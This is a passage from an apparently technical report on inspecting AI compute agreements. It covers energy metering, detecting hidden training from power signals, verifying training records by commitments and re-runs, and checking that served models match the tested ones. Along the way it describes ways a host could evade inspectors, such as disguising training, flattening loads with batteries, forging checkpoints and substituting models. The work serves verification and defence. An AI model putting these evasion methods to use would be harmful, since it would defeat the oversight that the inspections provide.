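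That is a worst case, and a single run may not be able to combine all the favorable conditions. To see what a host could achieve in practice, the researchers compared pairs of runs that did the same declared work and used the same total energy, so an inspector with only an energy meter could not have told them apart. In each pair, one run did the work on numbers that take more energy to multiply. The other used numbers that take less and put the saved energy into hidden operations, which amounted to between 19% and 41% of the machine's capacity.

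Further knowledge shrinks the bound. In this table each row adds to the knowledge in the rows above it:

| What the inspector knows | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs in energy, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a real language-model calculation | 0.071 |
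| That the chips stayed loaded with work and never sat cold | 0.059 |

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the host that a meter cannot confirm. The assumption is reasonable because the hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros and produced nothing of value. In the re-running row, the bound stays near 1 unless an outsider can observe the chips' clock speed, and no deployable method allows this. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up.

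They tested single chips, read the energy from the chips' own counters, and don't extend the formula to a whole site. The example site's 20,000 chips could theoretically perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Even if the best figure, 5.9%, applied to the whole site, it would amount to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly a third of the declared run. Under favorable conditions, a meter that measures only total energy can rule out a second run of the same size, but not a smaller one.

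### Where to put the meters

A few standard meters can measure the electricity supplied to a whole data center, but this includes electricity for cooling, lighting and ordinary processors, which the inspector has to subtract to find out what the AI chips used. In the example, a 10% error in the expected 38 GWh is 3.8 GWh. A working chip draws 1 kW more than an idle one, so this error could hide 3.8 million chip-hours of work, or 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization.

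Metering each chip separately gives the smallest error, but it may require redesigning servers to fit a measuring device between each chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power distribution unit that feeds each server as one way to count chip-hours. At the example site, with eight chips per server, that would take 2,500 meters. The inspector could place the meters in tamper-evident containers under cameras and take readings often or at random times, so that the host can't slow its chips just before a reading. To protect the host's secrets, the readings could stay on site, where inspectors would examine them under supervision. The host could also take apart a random sample of the meters to check that they record only power use.

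A host could bypass the meters with a hidden cable or an unmetered generator. The inspector can search for both and also compare the metered supply with the heat the site gives off, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The example site draws an average of 17.6 MW if it runs only the declared job and 28 MW if every chip is working. Water that warms by 10°C as it passes through a cooling system removes about 4.2 MW for every 100 liters per second, so removing the extra 10.4 MW would require roughly 250 more liters per second. If the pumps and cooling towers handle far more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the inspector has reason to look for another supply. Thermal images taken from outside can support the comparison.

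Generators also need fuel. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so producing the 22.4 GWh for a second full-size run would take about 5.6 million liters, or two 30,000-liter tanker deliveries a day for three months. A gas generator needs a pipeline with enough capacity instead of tankers. A battery would not help the host evade the total, because it has to be charged from another source.

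### Telling training from other work

If the host says the remaining chips were answering customers' requests, the inspector needs to tell that work, called inference, from training. In ordinary data centers, the two differ in how much power they use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reviews measurements in which training left about 3% of the rated power unused, compared with about 21% for inference, because the chips in a training run reach their peaks together. Training is harder to recognize when the host has disguised it.

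Four experiments from 2026 tested this. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce once a second, such as power, temperature, memory use and data passing between chip and server. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to sort the recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They then made 680 more with the training disguised.

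*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter on a whole site. It looked for the rhythm that training produces when thousands of chips alternate in unison, about once a second, between calculating and pausing to exchange results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested whether an H200 chip's current matched earlier recordings of permitted work. The method flagged anything unfamiliar, so it needed no examples of training.

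| Experiment | What it measured | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings on nine chip models | 98.2% of recordings sorted correctly | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |
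| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with permitted work | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged | All 188 hidden episodes caught |

The built-in readings are easy to collect, but they come from software that the host controls. A host could replay readings from a lawful job while running a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this, so their result doesn't yet help an inspector who distrusts the host. The inspector's own probe would avoid the problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

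In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective one trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, in short bursts mixed with ordinary inference. Training so few weights also gives the host less freedom to change the model. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power as the chip updated the weights raised detection to at least 98%.

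The simulated site meter is attractive because it needs no equipment inside the racks. It must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Utility meters that record use every 15 or 30 minutes are far too slow for this, though their records help check the total. Seven of the eight disguises hid at most about a quarter of the five-minute recordings. The eighth, which greatly varied how much work went into each update of the weights, hid 73% of the recordings in its strongest form. Over a full day, the method still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand.

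When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model with that disguise, they needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. If the same held for a large model, the 22.4 million remaining chip-hours would give the host the equivalent of a 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP run instead of a 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP run. However, the model had only 30 million weights and the power data came from a simulation, so tests at a real site could give quite different results.

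High detection rates don't solve the problem of a decoy run, because the inspector already expects to find the rhythm of training at a site with a declared run, and one meter for the whole site may not show that there are two runs. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that working out which run a rhythm belongs to, and how large that run is, would require the energy total, which is itself uncertain. The inspector should therefore meter the chips in the declared run separately from the rest. Any rhythm of training among chips that supposedly answer customers would then need an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, since processing a large batch of documents, or even a chip's own power controller, can produce a similar rhythm.

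A host could also install batteries that discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while the chips pause, so that the meter records a flat load. Some data centers may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. The inspector can move the meter between the batteries and the chips, or meter the batteries themselves, which charge and discharge in step with the chips' activity.

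Comparing chip activity with recordings of permitted work seems especially suited to inspections, because the host must declare that work anyway. But the method can fail if the recordings include training. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. Nothing looked wrong, because the monitor raised no alarms on permitted work and still caught ordinary training. Inspectors would need to control the chip while making the recordings, spread them over several days, and later test the monitor with training disguised to resemble the permitted work.

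False alarms would also be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, most of it idling. At the same rate, 20,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 2,300 alarms an hour. Inspectors couldn't investigate them all, but they wouldn't have to, because a secret run large enough to matter would set off alarms on thousands of chips for days, while false alarms should mostly be scattered.

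None of the four experiments measured traffic on the network that connects the servers. Scher and Thiergart propose using the network to prevent large training runs instead of detecting them. The inspector would divide the chips that answer customers into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text takes up little space, so the chips could still answer requests. A training run across many groups would have to exchange far more data. For a model with 500 billion weights, a full set of corrections at two bytes each is a terabyte, which would take more than 11 days to send at one megabyte per second. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken this barrier, but the inspector doesn't need to see the host's code to use it.

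### When the account misleads

A host can inflate its declared work by padding a job with useless instructions that it leaves out when it runs the job, or by declaring the same work twice under different names. Either way, the host gets credit for chip-hours that it can use for something else. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors examine the code for unnecessary instructions, perhaps with the help of an AI model. To make padding easier to find, they could also require the host to divide its training code into standard parts: one that makes the prediction and measures the error, one that works out the correction, and one that applies it. Since dividing the code may slow it down, the host could also submit the original version for timing, and the inspector would check that both versions give similar results. Comparing the results of different jobs should expose simple duplicates.

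Genuine non-AI work is harder to account for, because formulas for AI training don't apply to it. AI chips also run weather models, physics simulations and video processing. The monitor that compared chips with permitted work raised an alarm almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, so a host that forgot to declare a simulation would look much like one that was cheating. The simplest remedy is for the host to move such work to ordinary processors that the agreement doesn't cover. Otherwise, Baker and colleagues suggest identifying it from its code or data traffic, developing a separate way to check it, or, if it isn't sensitive, letting the inspector see it.

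Honest inefficiency is probably the most common cause of a suspicious remainder. Engineers write slow code, chips fail, and experiments wait for someone to fix them. A host may also keep chips lightly loaded to give customers fast answers. An inspector could confirm this by posing as a customer and timing the answers. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help hosts reach the utilization assumed in the accounting, perhaps in return for payment, since greater efficiency saves the host money on electricity. This help would give the host some technical knowledge, but Baker and colleagues consider the benefit limited because developers already commonly reach about 50% utilization.

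The larger the site, the smaller the share of chip-hours an inspector can leave unexplained. Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared runs above 10^25 FLOP. At 50% utilization, such a run takes 5.6 million chip-hours, or 13% of what 20,000 chips supply in 90 days. The host must account for the other 87%, which seems achievable even with rough estimates. At a site with 200,000 chips, the same run takes only 1.3% of the chip-hours. If a declared run occupies half of that site, the difference between 40% and 50% utilization amounts to almost 10% of the site's chip-hours, so the account alone could not rule out a forbidden run. The inspector would have to measure utilization far more precisely, divide the site into sections with separate accounts, or accept a higher threshold.

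## Testing whether the training record is genuine

A site's chip-hour account credits the host with the computing that its declared run needed. If the host invented part of that run, it can use the chip-hours credited for that part on something else, and the account will still balance. To rule this out, the inspector has to test the training record itself.

A complete record contains everything another developer would need to repeat the run: the training code and its settings, the data, the order in which the model saw the data, the random seeds (the starting numbers from which software derives its random choices), and the checkpoints. Each checkpoint should include the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight, because training can't resume properly without it. Most developers also keep hardware logs and a loss curve, a graph of the model's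 prediction error during training.

None of this proves much by itself, because anyone can type up a log or the numbers behind a loss curve. Even a curve that the inspector recalculates from the checkpoints can mislead. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small language model for part of a run, then faked the remaining checkpoints by blending the last real one with the weights they wanted to end up with. They chose the blending proportions so that the loss curve exactly matched the one from genuine training.

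### Committing first, choosing afterwards

In a stronger test, the host must fix its record before it knows which parts the inspector will check. It does this with commitments, which are short fingerprints, typically 32 bytes, that a hash function computes from files of any size. Changing one character of a file produces an unrelated fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is infeasible. The host can therefore hand over the fingerprint of a huge checkpoint without revealing any weights, but can't substitute another checkpoint later.

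Before the run starts, the host commits to the code, settings, data and seeds. During the run, it sends the inspector a fingerprint of each checkpoint as soon as the chips have written it. Each entry in this log also includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so removing or inserting one would change every later entry. The inspector must keep a copy, because a host with the only copy could rebuild the entire log. The host can still commit to a false checkpoint, but it must have that checkpoint ready when it sends the fingerprint.

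After the run, the inspector randomly chooses segments of the training, each running from one checkpoint to the next. For each segment, the host supplies the earlier checkpoint and the data, the inspector confirms that they match the fingerprints, and trusted chips repeat the training. Scher and Thiergart expect this partial re-execution to verify nearly every property of a run, including the model's architecture, settings and data. A run padded with useless instructions would still pass, so the inspector also has to look for padding in the code.

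The trusted chips would sit in a small data center that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. The host would reveal its weights and data only there, and only the verdict would leave. The machines doing the re-run should not have access to the recorded result, because a compromised machine could return it instead of doing the computation.

An honest repeat may not produce exactly the same weights, so the parties agree on a tolerance in advance. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to how far the segment moved the weights:

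relative error = distance between re-run and recorded weights / average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed to re-run each segment but increases the storage the host needs. The 90-day run on 10,000 chips used 21.6 million chip-hours to train a model with 500 billion weights. If the host saves 10,000 checkpoints, each segment covers 13 minutes of training, or 2,160 chip-hours. Re-running 60 segments takes about 130,000 chip-hours, which is 0.6% of the original run, or five and a half days on 1,000 trusted chips. But a checkpoint with its optimizer state takes up about 6 terabytes, at 12 bytes per weight, so the host has to store 60 petabytes, enough to fill 2,000 large hard disks. With a tenth as many checkpoints, the host needs a tenth of the storage, but re-running 60 segments takes 54 days on the same 1,000 chips.

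Choi and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this trade-off. The host retrains a chosen segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints more often, and the inspector then re-runs a short part of that segment.

### How many segments to re-run

If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments are false, re-running 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. If 1% are false, the same chance takes 299 segments, and if 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000. The number needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run.

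The formula assumes that the inspector draws the segments at random after the host has committed to them, and that the host can't predict or influence the draw. It also assumes that every false segment fails when the inspector re-runs it. If half of the false segments would pass within the tolerance, the 60 re-runs give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%.

A host can hide a large deception even when f is low. Suppose it secretly trains a second model on forbidden data, then swaps that model's weights into the middle of the declared run. The segments before and after the swap are genuine, so only one in 10,000 is false. That segment may conceal weeks of training, but an inspector who re-runs 299 segments has only a 3% chance of choosing it. If the host instead adds undeclared data throughout the run, nearly every segment is false, and a single re-run could expose the deception.

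The inspector therefore also needs tests cheap enough to apply to every segment, to show which ones deserve a re-run.

### Early proofs and the attacks on them

The research began with a different problem, which was how developers could prove that they had trained a model, for example after someone stole it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the developer log checkpoints and the order of the data, so that a checker could repeat some of the training steps. To save work, the checker could focus on the largest changes in the weights, on the theory that a forged record would contain suspicious jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as training the model.

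Later that year, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described forgeries that took less computation. The forger invented checkpoints, then altered the training data until it appeared to produce them. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found these attacks hard to reproduce. One worked on a standard image dataset only because the forger could choose the test settings, with 100 training steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. The attack failed when the researchers reduced both by a factor of ten.

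However, Fang and colleagues found attacks that took less computation and worked under many settings. Some exploited the tolerance, which lets a forger include steps that never happened. The rule of checking the largest changes was also a weakness, because a forger who knows it can steer the checker toward harmless segments. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove this kind of test secure without a better theory of how training behaves. They named commitments as a promising direction.

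In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to inspections. An inspector faces a harder problem than a court deciding who owns a model, because the host knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost. Shavit proposed that hosts commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know the final weights, and generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public algorithm. The seed requirement would keep a host from passing off a trained model as a random starting point, or reporting one long run as several short ones that each stay under a limit. Shavit did not have a provably secure test and suggested that inspectors keep some of their methods secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

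Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then built and tested part of such a system. In their scheme, the seed depends on a random number the host picks and a fingerprint of the entire dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the host later changes even one bit of the dataset, the seed changes, and the new order no longer fits the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to train on one dataset and afterwards invent an innocent one that explains the result.

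They also found a cheap way to check whether a checkpoint came from the data that the host claims. Language models briefly remember what they have just read, so their error on a recent passage is unusually low:

memorization = average error on passages the model never saw − error on this passage

The value peaks at the first checkpoint after the model sees the passage, then fades. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 of its 18,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models, but it weakened near the end of training. Applying the new tests to 1% of the data in every segment would take 1.3% of the computing used for the original run.

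They then falsified records in four ways:

| Falsification | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Splicing two runs into one record | A sudden jump in the weights, and little memory of data from before the splice |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | No sign that the model had just seen the declared data |
| Leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Too many declared passages that the model didn't remember |
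| Adding undeclared data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, then a mismatch when the researchers re-ran the segment |

The first row covers the host that swaps weights mid-run. The last row shows the main weakness of the memorization test, which can't detect undeclared data because the inspector doesn't know which passages to try. The added data was detectable from the weights only because there was a lot of it for one segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest amount of data in a few segments would go undetected, as would a small direct edit to the weights.

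An inspector enforcing a limit on the size of training runs can accept missing a few documents, but one enforcing a ban on training on certain weapons data can't, because a few documents may be the whole violation.

### What recent work has added

Two systems from 2026 try to close these gaps by re-running segments with less computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs beside the training code and writes a signed, chained log of every update. Each entry includes compact fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. The program replays about 1% of updates, chosen at random, on the same chips. It slowed training by at most 19% on models with up to 2 billion weights. In the paper's tests, it caught nearly all additions, removals and substitutions of data that were large enough to alter a model's behavior, while the memorization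 test of Choi and colleagues did not reliably catch additions.

By the sampling formula, if the program replays 1% of updates, a host that falsifies one update has a 99% chance of escaping detection, and it would have to falsify 299 before the chance of catching it reached 95%. The practical version also assumes that the host can't tamper with a scrambled program running on its own computers. That may be reasonable for researchers entering a public leaderboard, the use Liu and Sharma have in mind, but an inspector dealing with a state shouldn't rely on it.

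Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, keep the re-running outside the host's control and improve the comparison by using gradients instead of weights. Gradients are the corrections that the training algorithm calculates before it adjusts the weights. They show a cheat more clearly because later operations can shrink its trace. The researchers set the tolerance by repeating honest training on different chips and recording how much the gradients differ. They also look at the whole spread of differences, since one overall figure can hide a large change to a few weights.

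Their system blocked every attack they tried, including one by an opponent who knew the tolerance and tried to stay within it. That attack got past three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning and the memorization test, in at least one setting each. Checking added 14.3% to the computation used for training. The system still worked with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold.

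These results come from further training of existing models, which a customer had outsourced to a contractor and which often changed only a small set of added weights. Su and colleagues also deter cheating with a deposit that the contractor loses if caught, but a state has less reason to care about a deposit. They do not consider attacks on the optimizer state. Inspectors using the method would need to set the tolerance on chips they trust, because a host that supplied unusually noisy examples would get a looser tolerance.

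False alarms also become more likely as an inspector re-runs more segments. Su and colleagues' test wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results when the training setup stayed the same. At a rate of 0.5%, re-running 299 honest segments would give a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors should therefore re-run a failed segment again, preferably on other chips, before anybody accuses the host.

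Cryptography might eventually make re-running unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof would show the inspector that each update followed from the committed data and weights without revealing either. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that combine the proofs of individual updates into one certificate for a whole run. Developers have started with fine-tuning, in which only a small set of added weights changes. The computation required is still a serious obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights, and the example model is 50,000 times larger.

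No one has shown that any of these methods works on a frontier run against a determined state. Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem to detect code and data that a host has designed to fool partial re-execution.

### Chips that don't repeat results exactly

The tolerance is necessary because computers round most numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. In the common 32-bit format, 100 million plus 1 gives 100 million, because the next number the format can represent is 100,000,008. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, often in whatever order the parts finish, so repeating the same calculation can give a slightly different result. These differences feed into the next training step and grow.

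According to *SciCheck* (2026), repeating a few training steps from a committed starting point and committed data gives the same result except for noise. Whole runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models. An inspector should therefore re-run short segments from recorded checkpoints rather than retrain the model from scratch.

If the chips repeated their results exactly, the inspector wouldn't need to allow a tolerance that a forger could exploit. Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether this is practical. Su and colleagues consider exact replay difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed, because different chips and software add numbers in different orders. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a "tractable engineering problem." *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly treat exactly repeatable training as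 standard practice, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as repeatable from end to end.

The most complete demonstration is much smaller. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia chips for about four weeks. They fixed the order of every sum, every batch of data and every exchange between chips, and published a fingerprint for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary processor, an Apple computer or an Nvidia graphics card and should get the same result down to the last bit.

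| Approach | What repeats exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order on one kind of chip, in *DASH* | Training on the same hardware | Up to 37.9% lower speed, some of which better scheduling recovers |
| Fixed order on any hardware, in *OPEN-1B* | Every training step, even on other makes of chip | About five times slower |
| Calibrated tolerance, from Su and colleagues | Nothing; gradients must be close enough | 14.3% more computing, including the checks |

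A fivefold slowdown would stretch the 90-day example run to 450 days, which no frontier developer would accept. Donaghy and colleagues reached only about 5% utilization, compared with 27% for ordinary software on the same machines, and fingerprinting every step slowed the run further. Better engineering would surely reduce the gap, but nobody has shown by how much at frontier scale.

The two sides are partly talking about different requirements. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish between getting the same result twice on one machine and getting it on any machine, which is much harder. An inspector often needs only the easier one if the trusted data center has the same chips and software as the host. The host also has to record how it divided the work among its chips, because that affects the order in which numbers are added.

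Exact replay seems workable for one large declared run on uniform hardware. It is much less practical for a whole fleet, where developers mix several generations of chips and change their experimental code every day. An agreement could require exact replay for large runs and let the results of other replays differ from the record within a set tolerance. If the host's state makes its own chips, the inspector may have to re-run the training on hardware from a supplier that might be part of the deception. Repeating a few segments on foreign chips, and checking that the results match within a tolerance, would provide some protection.

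### When the model produces its own training data

Shuffling the data in advance works for pre-training but not for reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts at tasks, which don't exist when the run starts. The host also knows the current weights when it assembles each batch, so it could choose or invent attempts that change the weights in the way it wants. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend early commitments to it.

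A host can still commit in advance to the tasks, the grading code and the seeds that control the model's random choices. During the run, it can commit to each batch of attempts before using it for training. The inspector then picks some attempts and has trusted chips generate them again from the recorded checkpoint, task and seed. An attempt of 20,000 tokens takes the example model about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, or a few chip-minutes even at low utilization. The inspector could check 299 attempts with less compute than it takes to re-run one segment of pre-training. The inspector would also grade the attempts again and repeat a sample of the training updates.

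For this to work, generation has to be exactly repeatable, because one different token can change everything the model writes after it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reviews the progress. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to changes in the number of requests a chip handles at once. Its engineers fixed the order of the sums and got identical answers in 1,000 repeats, with a 61.5% slowdown. The SGLang team cut the slowdown to about 34% and helped extend the method to a complete reinforcement learning run. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, though only for one type of calculation within the model.

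Developers have their own reason to want repeatable attempts. They often generate attempts with one program and train with another, and the two assign different probabilities to the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that this mismatch can significantly affect learning, and describes how to make the two programs agree bit for bit. A host that already used such a method would find it easier to meet an inspector's demand for repeatable attempts.

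Tool use is harder to check, because the inspector can't reproduce the answers a model received when it searched the web or consulted another model during an attempt. The host could insert its own text and label it a search result. Inspectors could ask the host to run tools in a closed environment that the trusted data center can copy, but this would rule out some kinds of training. Otherwise they have to trust the host for that part of the record.

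### A genuine record and the runs outside it

If the host commits to the record on time, the random re-runs match and the low-compute tests show nothing odd, the inspector has good evidence that the recorded run took place. To pass all three checks without finding a new attack, the host would have to carry out nearly all the training it declared, as it would for a decoy run. The inspector also needs a separate check that the recorded run produced the model the host releases.

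Shavit proposed a version that would cover more than the declared run. AI chips would save fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random times, and the host would have to produce a genuine training record for each fingerprint that inspectors found. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine at a host with 100,000 chips, if each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average. Examining about 60 a year would give them a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. For the same chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would need to examine about 770 a year.

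Scher and Thiergart estimate that this kind of logging is one to five years away. It requires chips whose owner can't disable the logging without being noticed, and it covers only chips that the inspector knows about.

Without such chips, the host chooses which runs have records. Shavit points out that companies could publish commitments for all their declared runs without proving that they had trained nothing else. A hidden model could generate some of the declared model's training data. Every segment would still re-run correctly, since the declared model did train on that text. The run that produced the hidden model would not appear in the record.

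## Checking the tested model and whether the tests were rehearsed

Once the training record has passed inspection, the inspector knows which weights the run ended with. The host could still hand over different weights for testing, release different ones to customers, or prepare the model from that run for the test questions.

### From the final checkpoint to the model in service

The host commits to the final checkpoint just as it does to earlier ones, so the inspector already holds its fingerprint. Before testing, the inspector copies the checkpoint to a machine that the host doesn't control, computes the fingerprint again and checks that the two match. Reading a six-terabyte checkpoint at two gigabytes per second takes about 50 minutes. The tests should then run on that machine, because on the host's computers one program could report the fingerprint of the declared model while a different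 model answered the questions.

The model that answers customers is rarely the same file that training produced. Developers remove data needed only for training and usually compress the weights by storing each one in fewer bits. These changes give the file an unrelated fingerprint, even if the host has done nothing wrong. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression and get an identical file. The problem was mostly poor record-keeping. For four of the collections, they worked out two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

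An agreement could require the host to record these settings. The inspector would compress the committed checkpoint on a trusted machine and compare the result with files from a random sample of the host's servers. Liu and Tsai also tried a looser statistical comparison, but it missed a small edit aimed at one part of the model. An exact match is therefore worth the extra record-keeping.

The tested model can easily differ from the released one, as a public ranking showed in 2025. In April of that year, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that place, and Meta released different weights. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had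 customized the model to appeal to voters. When they added the released version to the ranking, it came 32nd.

Both models were real, and nobody had tampered with the votes. Comparing the two files' fingerprints would have revealed the difference immediately, but only if the ranking's rules had required the files to match. An inspection agreement should name the exact file under test, because one product name can cover several models.

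### Changes after the visit

Even an exact match holds only for the day of the comparison. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit can show only that one specific model met a rule on one date. It records a case in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed while the service kept reporting the same model name. None of the contracts the paper examined promised to notify customers of changes to a particular model. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in compliance documents may therefore not be the one customers use.

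A host that suppressed a dangerous ability before the visit can restore it afterward without training, by loading an earlier checkpoint. It can also add an ability by training on specialist data. For the example model, a billion tokens of further training takes 0.005% of the chip-hours that a site with 20,000 chips supplies in 90 days. The chip-hour account can't detect a run this small, and the run would also fall far below any likely limit on the size of training runs. But such a run could matter more to a ban on certain weapons knowledge than the rest of the model's training.

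If the model is available to customers, the inspector can watch for such changes from outside. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it might write. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that compares these probabilities over time and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. A one-token prompt worked almost as well as a longer one, so frequent checks need little computing.

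An alarm shows that something changed, but not what. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and new hidden instructions among the possible changes, and a host may make either of the last two for ordinary business reasons. After an alarm, the inspector would ask the host for an explanation and fingerprint the served files again. The host might also have to report every change to the weights and submit the model for a new test if its abilities could have grown. None of this covers a copy that the host keeps for its own use and never connects to the public service.

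### Re-running answers to find a substitute

Checking files on servers doesn't prove that those files produced the answers customers received. To test this, the inspector can collect some answers and try to regenerate them with the committed weights. A model writes by scoring every possible next token, adding random noise generated from a seed, and choosing the token with the highest total. If the host reveals the seed, trusted chips can reproduce the noise and should choose nearly the same tokens.

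Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turned this into a measurement for each token:

mismatch = total score of the token the inspector's copy would choose − total score, on that copy, of the token the host reported

The mismatch is zero when the two tokens are the same, as they were more than 98% of the time in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the researchers could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Once a trusted machine has loaded the weights, re-running 5,000 tokens on the example model takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, or less than one chip-minute even at low utilization.

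With the largest model tested, which had 30 billion weights, the method's standard version struggled to detect the smallest changes when the provider and the checker used different kinds of chips. Exact matching would solve this problem. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced answers bit for bit by using software on one Nvidia chip to imitate another's rounding. The provider would have to supply the right records, including how it grouped requests, but it wouldn't have to slow down its service.

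An inspector posing as a customer has no seed and sees only text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, offers a test for this situation. It runs each answer through the claimed model and calculates how surprising the model finds the text:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A provider may legitimately make its answers more or less random than usual, which shifts all the scores together. The test first corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many high scores suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

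The developers tried the test on two open models and a range of substitutes, with the substitute writing one answer in ten. Using 200 answers, the test detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It falsely flagged no honest provider more than 7% of the time, and the requests for one check cost less than $0.16. In one setting, however, the test never detected the previous version of the same model, and detected it only 7% of the time even when that version wrote a quarter of the answers. A dishonest host would probably choose a closely related model like this, such as an earlier checkpoint.

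Simpler methods do worse. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copy, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is no more useful, because a hidden instruction can make it give a false one. Comparing test scores also misses small changes. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%.

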